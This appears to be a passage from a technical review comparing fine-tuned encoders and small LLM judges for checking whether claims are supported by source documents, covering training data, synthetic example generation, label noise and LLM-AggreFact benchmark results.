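Llama-3.1-8B ranked the pairs as well as MiniCheck-FT5, but its balanced accuracy was almost 5 points lower. Much of that gap probably comes from where its scores fall relative to 50%, which a developer could correct with a few hundred labelled examples and no training. Gemma 2 9B, an untuned model from Google, matched the fine-tuned MiniCheck-FT5 on both measures. The test may favour untuned models, though, because each pair contains much less information than an ordinary sentence and MiniCheck-FT5 was not trained on claims in this form.

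### Worked examples in the prompt

Seo and colleagues tried to improve untuned models by adding nine worked examples to the prompt, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". They took the cases from ANLI's third round and their own synthetic data. Each example includes the reasoning about the claim as well as the label. Larger models drafted this reasoning, and the researchers then checked and refined it.

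The nine examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 67.2% to 73.9%, Qwen2.5-32B from 81.2% to 83.9% and GPT-4o from 83.3% to 87.3%. Four other sets of nine, made in the same way, gave Llama-3.1-8B between 73.4% and 75.1%, so its gain didn't depend on one particular set. Seo and colleagues report in one place that examples helped 12 of 13 models, and in another that they helped all but one of 12. The second count is probably right, because the study included 12 general-purpose models and the thirteenth judge was the fine-tuned MiniCheck-7B. The exception seems to be Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost about 2 points on the LLM-AggreFact datasets.

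Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because a short instruction can't cover all the borderline cases. This explanation fits their results on ambiguous claims, for which the document gave incomplete or indirect information and which they had set aside from the main test. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 88% of these claims without examples and 67% with them. This shows that examples can make a judge stricter, but the change isn't necessarily an improvement because these claims have no agreed answer.

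Examples don't always help. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, with three labels instead of two. Its macro-F1 was 46.6% without examples, 50.7% with one and 45.9% with three. Accuracy was nearly 5 points higher with three examples than with none, despite the slightly lower macro-F1. This pattern is expected from a judge that chooses the most common label too often.

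### RefChecker's trained versions of Mistral

Hu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B in two ways, using at most 4,000 examples from ANLI. One was LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA and trains only B and A, which are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many.

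The other method predicted the label from Mistral's internal vectors instead of its written output. Each layer produces vectors that represent the text as Mistral processes the document and the claim. Hu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these vectors, using either one layer or all of them, and left Mistral's own weights unchanged. This turns a generative model into something close to an NLI classifier.

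Every version was tested on about 11,000 human-labelled claims from the responses of seven language models. Each claim was a short triplet of subject, relation and object.

| Checker | Trained for entailment on | Macro-F1, three labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | nothing | 46.6% | 69.4% |
| Mistral 7B, one example in the prompt | nothing | 50.7% | 76.7% |
| Mistral 7B with LoRA | 4,000 ANLI pairs | 58.0% | 77.8% |
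| Mistral 7B with a classifier on its internal vectors | up to 4,000 ANLI pairs | 60.8% | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa-NLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 55.9% | 76.6% |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million examples from several tasks | 59.5% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning Mistral with LoRA raised its macro-F1 by more than 11 points. The tuned model scored higher than RoBERTa-NLI but slightly lower than AlignScore, which has about one-twentieth as many parameters. LoRA did worse with fewer examples, reaching only 52.6% with 2,000 pairs.

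The best version of Mistral used the classifier on its internal vectors. It beat AlignScore by 1.3 points on average, leading by 5 points on tasks such as summarizing a given text but trailing by almost 3 points on answers based on retrieved web documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on short paragraphs left the Mistral checkers poorly prepared for long documents.

The gap between 46.6% and 60.8% cannot come from the language model's weights, which are identical in both cases. Mistral's internal vectors already contained much of the information needed to tell entailment from contradiction, but prompting failed to turn it into the right label. The most useful single layer was usually near the middle of the network rather than at the end, where the model prepares its next token. Fine-tuning a small LLM judge may therefore work partly by connecting an existing ability to the right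 output.

### How Si and colleagues trained FaithLens

FaithLens, the judge that explains its verdicts, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its training data came from the 52,268 labelled document-claim pairs in the public collection behind FactCG. Si and colleagues used 35,554 pairs for supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and kept the other 16,714 for reinforcement learning.

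The pairs had labels but no explanations. To add them, Si and colleagues gave each of the 35,554 pairs to DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger reasoning model, which wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. They then applied three filters in turn:

| Filter | What it keeps | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Label correctness | examples for which DeepSeek's verdict matches the dataset's label | 14,258 |
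| Explanation quality | examples whose explanation makes the correct label more probable | 4,363 |
| Data diversity | examples that help with several different kinds of case | 5,004 |

The label filter removed 40% of the data. Some of the discarded labels may have been wrong, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Think scored 84.4% on the human-labelled test. The filter would also remove difficult examples that DeepSeek got wrong, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave too many easy examples.

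The explanation filter uses perplexity, which for a one-token label is 1 divided by the label's probability. It computes the correct label's perplexity under the untuned Llama model twice, first with the document, the claim and DeepSeek's reasoning as input, and then with the explanation added. If the explanation raises the label's probability from 80% to 90%, perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.11 and the filter keeps the example. It discards examples where the explanation makes no difference.

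For the diversity filter, Si and colleagues grouped the examples into 10 clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each. They kept a candidate if adding it to the prompt as a demonstration made the correct label more probable for at least five of those 10 examples. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the reasoning, explanations and labels of the 11,929 examples that passed all three filters.

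Supervised training teaches the model to imitate DeepSeek's text, and every word counts, whether or not it helps with the verdict. The reinforcement stage uses results instead. The model writes seven responses for each claim, and each response can earn up to three points:

- one point if the verdict matches the label
- one point if an untuned Llama-3.1-8B gives the correct verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation
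- one point if the response has the required format

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the seven responses with each other. If four earn 3 points and three earn 1 point, the average is about 2.1, so training makes responses like the first four more likely and responses like the other three less likely. If all seven earn the same number of points, the comparison favors none of them. A further term in the calculation penalizes moving the model too far from its starting point.

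The reader in the second reward has to be weak. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think as the reader instead, the final judge scored slightly lower and its explanations got worse, probably because a strong reader can reach the correct verdict despite a bad explanation. An explanation that confidently states the right verdict but gives a poor reason could still persuade a weak reader and earn the point.

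### Which parts of the recipe matter

Si and colleagues removed parts of the recipe and measured average macro-F1 on the same 12 datasets:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning on all 52,000 examples, verdict only | 79.1% |
| Both stages, without any filtering | 81.2% |
| Supervised stage only, without reinforcement learning | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only, without the supervised stage | 83.4% |
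| Both stages, without the explanation reward | 85.7% |
| Full recipe | 86.4% |

Plain fine-tuning accounts for 22.8 of the 30.1 points gained, or about three quarters. It uses only labelled pairs and a one-word answer, without explanations or reinforcement learning. The rest of the recipe adds the other 7.3.

Filtering matters more than the amount of data. Without it, the two-stage recipe scored below reinforcement learning alone, so supervised training on unfiltered text hurt performance. Of the three filters, the one for correct labels affected verdicts most, and removing it lowered the score by 2.9 points. The explanation reward added only 0.7 points of macro-F1, which could be due to chance with about 1,200 test claims.

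Si and colleagues repeated the procedure on two Qwen2.5 models. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 73.3% to 83.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 73.9% to 84.9%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17 points below the smaller Qwen model before training and 3 points above it afterward. A model's score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well it can judge after fine-tuning.

### Does written reasoning improve accuracy?

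In the ablation by Si and colleagues, the model that gives only a verdict scored 79.1%, and the one trained to write both reasoning and an explanation scored 82.6% before reinforcement learning. A version trained to write reasoning but no explanation scored 81.2%. One trained to write an explanation but no reasoning scored 75.8%, lower than the verdict-only model.

Seo and colleagues reached a different conclusion with ClearCheck, another judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on two responses to each example, a direct answer and a reasoned one, both written by Llama-3.1-405B. The quantity that training minimizes is the average of the two losses:

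loss = ½ × (−log P(direct answer) − log P(reasoning and answer))

The finished judge can work with or without reasoning, and it scored 83.8% in both modes. Users can also turn reasoning on or off in other judges, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, so both modes can be tested with the same weights.

| Judge | Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearCheck (Llama-3.1-8B) | macro-F1 | 83.8% | 83.8% |
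| The same method, ANLI data only | macro-F1 | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| ClearCheck data on InternLM2.5-7B | macro-F1 | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | balanced accuracy | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | balanced accuracy | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Lynx-8B | accuracy | 71.9% | 83.0% |

In the first five rows, reasoning raises or lowers the score by less than a point. Granite Guardian's small gains come from different datasets in each version. On WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset, reasoning raised version 3.3's score by 5.3 points but lowered version 4.1's by 1.6.

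Lynx is the exception, probably because of its training. ClearCheck and Granite Guardian are designed to answer with or without reasoning first. Lynx is designed to reason first, so it may have had little or no training in answering directly. Its 11-point loss when reasoning is turned off shows that Lynx depends on reasoning, but doesn't show that a judge trained to answer directly would do as badly.

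The results for FaithLens and ClearCheck conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Si and colleagues compared models with different training, while Seo and colleagues compared two ways of using one model. When Seo and colleagues left the reasoned responses out of the training, ClearCheck's score for direct answers fell from 83.8% to 80.9%. That 2.9-point drop is close to the 3.5-point gap between Si and colleagues' verdict-only model and their supervised one. In both studies, training on written reasoning went with a better judge, and in ClearCheck this held even when the judge answered without reasoning first.

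The comparison within FaithLens also involves several changes at once. The verdict-only model trained on all 52,000 unfiltered examples and the other on 11,929 filtered ones, so some of the 3.5-point difference may come from cleaner data. FaithLens and ClearCheck also used different teachers. On Si and colleagues' test, with no examples in the prompt, FaithLens's teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, scored 84.4% and ClearCheck's, Llama-3.1-405B, scored 75.8%, so FaithLens probably learned from better reasoning.

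The largest difference between the recipes is that FaithLens also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that ends in the correct verdict, whereas ClearCheck is trained only to imitate its teacher. This stage added 3.8 points. It may make written reasoning more useful than imitation does, or it may simply be a better way to train on labels, in which case a judge that answers directly could benefit just as much. Separating these explanations would require applying the same reinforcement learning, with the same filtered data, to a judge that gives only a verdict. Si and colleagues didn't report that experiment, or a test of the finished FaithLens with its reasoning turned off.

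## What training data does each kind of judge need?

Developers have fine-tuned good judges of both kinds on fewer than 100,000 examples. For encoders and other models under 1 billion parameters, the type of example has mattered much more than the number. Small LLM judges seem less sensitive to the type of example, and they perform fairly well when fine-tuned on a standard NLI dataset alone.

| Judge | Starting model | Training examples | Source of the examples |
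|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | T5, 11 billion parameters | 1,697,000 | several NLI datasets |
| AlignScore | RoBERTa-large | 4,700,000 | seven existing language tasks |
| MiniCheck-DBTA and MiniCheck-FT5 | DeBERTa-v3-large and Flan-T5-large | 35,000 | 21,000 from ANLI, 14,000 synthetic |
| MiniCheck-7B | InternLM2.5-7B | 35,000 | ANLI and new synthetic data |
| FactCG | DeBERTa-v3-large, among others | 52,000 | MiniCheck's 35,000, plus 17,000 multi-hop examples |
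| ClearCheck | Llama-3.1-8B | 82,000 | 57,000 from ANLI, 25,000 synthetic multi-hop examples |
| FaithLens | Llama-3.1-8B | 28,000 | FactCG's data after filtering |

These counts cover only fine-tuning data. Every model had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and the Llama models had seen far more of it than the encoders had.

AlignScore has the largest training set. Its developers took examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and summarization, and recast them as pairs of texts in which one may or may not support the other. *MiniCheck* reports that AlignScore averaged 70.4% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, against 61.0% for T5-NLI-Mixed, which is about 30 times AlignScore's size but was trained only on NLI data. AlignScore's training set is both larger and more varied, so this comparison can't show whether size or variety helped.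 MiniCheck-FT5 scored 74.7% with less than 1% as many training examples as AlignScore, which suggests that quantity isn't the main factor.

### MiniCheck's two kinds of synthetic example

Labelling real grounding errors is slow, and most collections of them serve only as test sets. MiniCheck therefore used GPT-4 to create 14,000 training examples from about 400 Wikipedia claims and 300 news articles. Half come from the claim-to-document method and half from the document-to-claim method.

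The claim-to-document method starts with a claim and generates documents for it. For example, the made-up claim "The Alder Bridge, the work of a Norland firm, opened before the Moss Tunnel" contains two facts.

1. A language model splits the claim into its two facts: the bridge opened before the tunnel, and a Norland firm built the bridge.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, and a reader needs both to establish it. For the first fact they might be "The Alder Bridge opened in 2011" and "The Moss Tunnel opened in 2014". For the second, they might be "Holt & Sons built the Alder Bridge" and "Holt & Sons is a Norland firm".
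3. GPT-4 writes a passage that conveys all four sentences in its own words but doesn't state the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more passages, each from only three of the four sentences. Without the tunnel's date, for example, a reader can't tell which opened first, so the passage doesn't support the claim.
5. The developers also use each fact as a claim of its own, so one passage yields several examples.

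| Passage | Whole claim | Opening order only | Builder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | supported | supported | supported |
| Without the tunnel's date | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
| Without the firm's home | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

Each claim appears with both labels, so a classifier can't infer the label from the claim alone, as it can for many MNLI examples. It also has to check every fact in the claim, because a single missing sentence can change the label.

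Removing a sentence from a passage doesn't always remove the passage's support for a claim, because the remaining text may still imply the missing fact. The developers used GPT-4 to check for this and discarded the 53% of intended "unsupported" passages that still supported the claim.

Document-to-claim starts with a real news article of about 500 words. The developers cut it into three parts, and GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each. Suppose the summary of the first part is the claim about the bridge. The developers delete one sentence at a time from that part, and GPT-4 judges whether the shortened text still supports each fact in the summary. Deleting the sentence with the tunnel's date would make the claim unsupported, but deleting a remark about traffic probably would not. The developers also pair the summary with the other two parts of the article, which may repeat some of its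 information in different words.

Document-to-claim examples train the model on real writing, but their labels depend on GPT-4's verdicts. The claim-to-document method gives more control over which facts are missing, though its documents are artificial. MiniCheck reports the best results from training on ANLI and the claim-to-document examples first, then on the document-to-claim examples. It suggests that ending with real articles may keep the model from adapting too closely to GPT-4's style.

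### What the synthetic examples add

The clearest evidence comes from Flan-T5-large, which the developers trained on several combinations of data and tested on the ten original LLM-AggreFact datasets with a threshold of 50%:

| Training data | Examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of ANLI | 21,000 | 59.9% |
| All of ANLI | 163,000 | 61.4% |
| Part of ANLI, claim-to-document | 28,000 | 71.5% |
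| Part of ANLI, document-to-claim | 28,000 | 72.7% |
| Part of ANLI, both synthetic sets | 35,000 | 74.7% |

The smaller ANLI set contains only pairs that fooled a model. Adding the other 142,000 pairs raised the score by 1.5 points, while adding 7,000 synthetic examples raised it by 11.6 or 12.8 points. Every row uses the same model and test, so this is strong evidence that the kind of example matters more than the number of examples.

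However, the table overstates how much the synthetic data improves the model's judgment. When the developers chose the best threshold for each dataset using separate validation data, the model trained on part of ANLI rose from 59.9% to 69.1%, while the full MiniCheck-FT5 rose only from 74.7% to 75.1%. The gap shrank from 14.8 points to 6, so more than half of the original gap came from the threshold. The remaining 6 points reflect better separation of supported and unsupported claims.

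Further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples also improved AlignScore, from 70.4% to 72.7% with a fixed threshold and from 72.2% to 73.7% with tuned thresholds. The synthetic set is 0.3% the size of AlignScore's original training set.

MiniCheck also tested whether such an elaborate procedure was necessary, using simpler examples made by asking GPT-4 directly for documents that did or didn't support a claim, or by asking it to insert errors into correct summaries. Flan-T5 trained on 7,000 examples of inserted errors did worse than random guessing on unseen claim-to-document examples. When trained on 7,000 document-to-claim examples, it beat the simpler versions and a model trained on all of ANLI. This test favours MiniCheck's methods because they also produced the test examples, but it suggests that asking directly for errors produces poor training data.

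A later study helps explain why. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately on several datasets and tested it on unseen examples from each. Its F1 for detecting unsupported answers was 99.6% on HaluEval, whose wrong answers a language model wrote on request, but 67.1% on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which contains errors that models made naturally. Errors written on request seem to have recognizable patterns, which a judge can learn without learning to compare an answer with its source. MiniCheck's methods mostly avoid this problem because they change the document rather than the claim.

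### FactCG's relation graphs

Lei and colleagues saw two weaknesses in MiniCheck's data. Checking its claims usually required combining fewer statements than checking real model-written claims does, and the document-to-claim method needs many GPT-4 verdicts when documents are long. For example, a 10-sentence part of a document and a summary with 2 facts require 20 verdicts. The labels also can't be much better than GPT-4's judgment.

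Their alternative starts from a graph, which is a set of entities and the relations that link them. Suppose an article mentions that Holt & Sons built the Alder Bridge, that the firm has its head office in Velby, and that Velby is in Norland. The method then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the relations in the article. Here they form a path with three steps: Alder Bridge, Holt & Sons, Velby, Norland.
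2. A program selects a path with three or four steps.
3. GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions every entity on the path, such as "Holt & Sons, from Velby in Norland, built the Alder Bridge." The original article and this claim form a supported example.
4. The program picks one relation at random, and GPT-4o rewrites the article without it. If it removes the location of the head office, the article still mentions Holt & Sons and Velby but no longer connects them. The rewritten article and the same claim form an unsupported example.

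The label on each of these pairs depends on whether GPT-4o has removed a relation, not on a language model's verdict. Lei and colleagues argue that this lets their judge become more accurate than GPT-4o, which wrote its training data. The labels can still be wrong, for example if GPT-4o writes a claim that goes beyond the path or leaves the removed relation stated elsewhere in the article.

This method produced only 2,068 of the roughly 17,000 examples that FactCG adds to MiniCheck's data. The other 14,646 come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two existing sets of questions that require information from several passages. GPT-4o turns each question and answer into a statement. Lei and colleagues created unsupported cases by deleting a relation from the HotpotQA documents and by using MuSiQue questions that the documents can't answer. About 83% of these question-based examples are supported, while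 the article-based ones are evenly split.

Lei and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large separately on each of the three training sets and chose the best threshold for each of the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets. Balanced accuracy was 73.4% with AlignScore's 4.7 million examples, 74.1% with MiniCheck's 35,000 and 77.2% with FactCG's 52,000. On this encoder, MiniCheck's data did about as well as AlignScore's, which had more than 100 times as many examples.

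The size of FactCG's advantage depends on the encoder and the threshold:

| Starting model | MiniCheck data, tuned thresholds | FactCG data, tuned thresholds | MiniCheck data, 50% threshold | FactCG data, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (from AlignScore) | 74.4% | 75.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 74.1% | 77.2% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Flan-T5-large | 75.5% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

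FactCG's data helps all three models when the threshold is tuned, but only DeBERTa when the threshold is fixed at 50%. A developer who can't tune the threshold may therefore gain nothing from it with the other two models.

Lei and colleagues also removed parts of their data and trained the models again:

| Data removed | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,068 examples from articles | −0.73 | −0.54 | −1.07 |
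| 14,646 examples from questions | −0.70 | −0.09 | −0.90 |
| Both | −1.85 | −3.08 | −1.26 |

In the DeBERTa column, removing either set barely lowers the score, but removing both lowers it by 3.08 points. The model may learn the same skill from either set, so one is enough. In that case, about 2,000 well-chosen examples can work nearly as well as 17,000.

The last row may also involve more than a change of data. With both sets removed, the DeBERTa scores match those Lei and colleagues report for MiniCheck's DeBERTa model on every dataset. Unlike MiniCheck's, FactCG's DeBERTa model puts each document and claim into a written question with "Yes" and "No" as options. It also processes documents in pieces of 550 tokens, while MiniCheck's uses pieces of about 400. If the last row shows the published MiniCheck model, these differences may account for some of the 3.08 points.

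One small dataset, AggreFact-CNN, strongly affects the average. Removing both sets lowered the DeBERTa model's score on it by 10.1 points, which accounts for 0.9 of the 3.08-point average drop. The dataset has only about 56 unsupported claims, so a few different verdicts can change its score noticeably. Lei and colleagues found the overall difference statistically significant when they resampled the test claims, but they trained each model only once, so the test doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

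### Data for small LLM judges

The larger MiniCheck model is trained the same way as the smaller ones, but sources disagree about how much of its data is synthetic. Seo and colleagues write that its 35,000 examples consist of 14,000 from ANLI and 21,000 synthetic ones. *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the description by the model's developer, Bespoke Labs, lists 21,000 from ANLI and 14,000 synthetic, with 7,000 from each of MiniCheck's two methods. The developer's figures are probably right, since they match the split for the smaller models.

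The model is a fine-tuned InternLM2.5-7B. The "Llama" in its name refers to Llama-3.1-405B, which wrote the synthetic examples. Bespoke Labs attributes many of the improvements over the smaller MiniCheck models to how it selected the data, and only part to the larger size. The data is private, so other researchers can't easily check this.

Seo and colleagues compared this model with two judges based on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one on ANLI alone and the other, ClearCheck, on ANLI and their own multi-hop data. The table gives macro-F1 on their cleaned test collection:

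| Judge | Training data | All datasets | LLM-AggreFact | CoverBench | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 21,000 ANLI, 14,000 synthetic | 81.2% | 82.0% | 59.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57,000 ANLI | 81.1% | 80.8% | 58.5% | 75.6% |
| ClearCheck | 57,000 ANLI, 25,200 multi-hop | 83.8% | 81.1% | 66.0% | 81.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on ANLI matched MiniCheck-7B overall, although it had seen no examples made for grounding checks. Flan-T5 gained little from ANLI alone. The RefChecker results in the previous section also suggest that ANLI can be enough for some models, since a version of Mistral 7B trained on at most 4,000 ANLI pairs slightly outscored AlignScore.

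ANLI may mainly teach these larger models to express an ability they already have. But their results are hard to compare with Flan-T5's, because Seo and colleagues trained their judges on answers and reasoning written by Llama-3.1-405B, whereas Flan-T5 was trained only on labels. The two studies also used different test claims and measures.

To create ClearCheck's additional data, a language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, asks a question about something in that fact, and answers the question from another article. In one example, the fact is that computers can execute programs, and the question is what a program is. After several rounds, the model writes a claim that depends on all the articles it used. To create unsupported examples, Seo and colleagues remove some of the articles or change a detail in the claim.

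These examples raised the score by 7.5 points on CoverBench, whose claims concern complex material such as financial tables, and by 5.4 points on HoVer, whose claims combine several Wikipedia articles. The gain was only 0.3 points on LLM-AggreFact, whose claims are more ordinary. The new data therefore helped mostly on claims that need complex reasoning. ClearCheck also trained on 44% more examples than the ANLI-only judge, but quantity alone would probably have raised the scores more evenly.

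Si and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of judge on the same data. They trained a Llama model to give only a verdict, using the documents, claims and labels from FactCG's 52,000 examples. It had a macro-F1 of 79.1%, compared with 78.2% for FactCG's own encoder on the same test. The Llama model has about 18 times as many parameters, but the 0.9-point difference on about 1,200 claims could be due to chance.

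The full FaithLens recipe raised the Llama model's score to 86.4%. An encoder that outputs only a score can't learn from written reasoning in the same way, but it could train on FaithLens's filtered labels, so some of the improvement might carry over.

The comparison with FactCG uses only one amount of training data, so it doesn't show which kind of judge needs fewer examples. To test that, researchers would need to train both on the same 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 examples, for instance, and compare the scores at each size. The ANLI results suggest that the small LLM judge would do better with very little data, but those results come from separate studies.

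### How much do wrong labels matter?

Synthetic data contains many questionable labels. Three of MiniCheck's developers independently labelled 40 examples from each of its two methods for generating data, without seeing the original labels, and then settled their disagreements. The original labels matched the agreed labels for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples. The individual annotators' labels matched only somewhat more often, at 85% and 88%. With 40 examples of each kind, these figures could easily be off by 10 points.

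Many of the disagreements were over borderline cases. One claim was that a woman "lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge". The passage mentions only that the couple lived in Spean Bridge after their marriage, so a reader has to decide whether the wedding probably took place there. The synthetic data improved the judges even though roughly a fifth of its labels were doubtful.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels more directly. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from source documents, and collected several human labels for each. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on the final human labels and on four sets of noisy ones, and tested every version against clean labels:

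| Training labels | Share wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | – | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Labels from a large language model | about 25% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Dissenting labels from selected annotators | 15% | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 15% | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Random changes | 15% | 63.1% | 73.2% |

Wrong labels lowered F1 by 2 to 3.2 points, a modest loss given how many labels were wrong. FaithLens lost a similar 2.9 points without its filter for correct labels. The language model's labels contained the most errors but lowered F1 the least, so a developer who can't afford human labels for training may lose only about 2 points.

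Chen and colleagues expected realistic errors, which tend to fall on difficult cases, to do more harm than random ones. They say in their introduction that realistic errors are more harmful, but the F1 scores don't show this, and they report no significant difference when discussing the results. Accuracy gives their expectation some support, since it fell by 2.6 to 4.3 points with realistic errors and rose slightly with random ones.

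The experiment didn't include an encoder, so it can't show whether encoders tolerate wrong labels as well as Mistral does. Even with clean labels, the fine-tuned Mistral scored below the 69.4% F1 of a large language model that had no training for the task.

### Adapting a judge to finance

General training data may not prepare a judge for a specialized field. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) adapted MiniCheck-7B to financial documents, where a small error in a figure or date can be costly. They used a language model to extract numerical claims from passages in FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with supporting evidence. They then used six procedures to produce 14,304 training examples.

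Take the invented claim "Revenue rose to $4.2 billion in 2022." Two of the procedures keep it supported, by rewording the claim or by shortening the document to the relevant details. The other four make it unsupported by changing the document:

- deleting the evidence for the claim
- slightly altering a detail, such as changing $4.2 billion to $4.3 billion
- assigning the figure to the wrong year or company
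- adding a statement that conflicts with the claim

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCheck-7B on these examples with LoRA and tested it on unseen examples of their own and on two outside datasets:

| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own test | 67.3% | 86.4% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| FinDVer | 59.7% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| Fin-Fact | 53.1% | 60.7% | 58.6% | 62.6% |

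The outside datasets give the fairer estimate, with accuracy gains of 6.4 and 4 points. FISCAL's own test examples come from the same six procedures as its training data, so the adapted judge had already been trained on the same kinds of change. Only language models checked the labels, and Sharma and colleagues kept an example only if two of them agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Precision and recall both rose on all three test sets. A lower threshold would normally raise one and lower the other, so the judge seems to have become better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

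Sharma and colleagues then left out one procedure at a time. Without the reworded claims, F1 on their own test fell from 86.4% to 66.9%, slightly below the score before any financial training. Leaving out either the examples with deleted evidence or those with altered details changed F1 by less than half a point. They conclude that varied wording is essential. But rewording is also one of only two procedures that produce supported examples, so removing it may have left the judge with too many unsupported ones. Recall fell from 85% to 53% while precision rose, which is consistent with the judge having learned to reject too many claims. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to replace the reworded claims with other supported examples.

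## Which judge is more accurate when the test is the same?

An encoder with under half a billion parameters can score within a point of a small LLM judge with 8 billion when both train on the same claims and labels. Small LLM judges have been far more accurate on whole responses of 100 words or more, although part of that gap probably comes from how researchers trained the encoders.

### The first LLM-AggreFact results

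*MiniCheck* published the first scores on LLM-AggreFact in 2024. They are averages of balanced accuracy over the ten original datasets, with a fixed threshold that was 50% for most judges:

| Judge | Kind of model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | encoder-decoder trained only on NLI data | 11 billion | 61.0% |
| SummaC-ZS | NLI classifier adapted to whole documents | 60 million | 67.9% |
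| AlignScore | specialized encoder | 355 million | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | specialized encoder | about 400 million | 72.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | specialized encoder-decoder | 770 million | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | large general model, not fine-tuned | not public | 75.3% |

This comparison includes no fine-tuned judges with 1 to 10 billion parameters, so it shows how encoders compare with GPT-4 but not with small LLM judges.

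The averages also hide large differences between datasets. All six judges, including T5-NLI-Mixed, score between 85% and 88% on REVEAL, whose claims are single steps of reasoning. On ExpertQA they all score between 55% and 60%, not far above guessing. These two datasets contribute little to the ranking. MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4 nearly tie overall, but GPT-4 leads by 8 points on WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset, and MiniCheck-FT5 leads by 7 on ClaimVerify, which contains sentences from AI search engines. A developer choosing between them would learn more from the results on the dataset closest to the planned use than from the average.

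### FactCG and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck

RAGTruth, which was added to LLM-AggreFact later, has more test claims (16,371) than the other ten datasets combined, but it counts for only one eleventh of the average.

Without tuning for each dataset, Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter judge scores 1.8 points higher than FactCG's DeBERTa encoder on the eleven datasets. *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives 77.4% for the judge, tested without tuning on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, and FactCG scores 75.6% with a threshold of 50% throughout. Lei and colleagues report 77.2% for FactCG, which narrows the gap to 0.2 points, but they chose a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled validation examples. The larger judge might also gain from tuning.

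Even the 1.8-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has about 16 times as many parameters as FactCG and was trained on different, private data.

The earlier scores for Lei and colleagues' own models allow a closer comparison. With tuned thresholds, Flan-T5, which is about twice the size of DeBERTa, scored 1.4 points higher than DeBERTa when both were trained on MiniCheck's data and 0.5 points lower when both were trained on FactCG's. Lei and colleagues suggest that encoders may be naturally suited to classification, but these results are weak support for this because which model scores higher depends on the training data.

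### Both kinds of judge on FactCG's data

As mentioned above, Si and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples as FactCG's encoder. Their test, on cleaned versions of the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer, also included other fine-tuned judges:

| Judge | Parameters | Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million examples from seven tasks | 75.6% |
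| FactCG | 435 million | FactCG's 52,000 examples | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict only | 8 billion | FactCG's 52,000 examples | 79.1% |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | ANLI and synthetic examples, with written reasoning | 80.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 35,000 examples, partly private | 80.7% |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | FactCG's data, filtered, with written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 86.4% |

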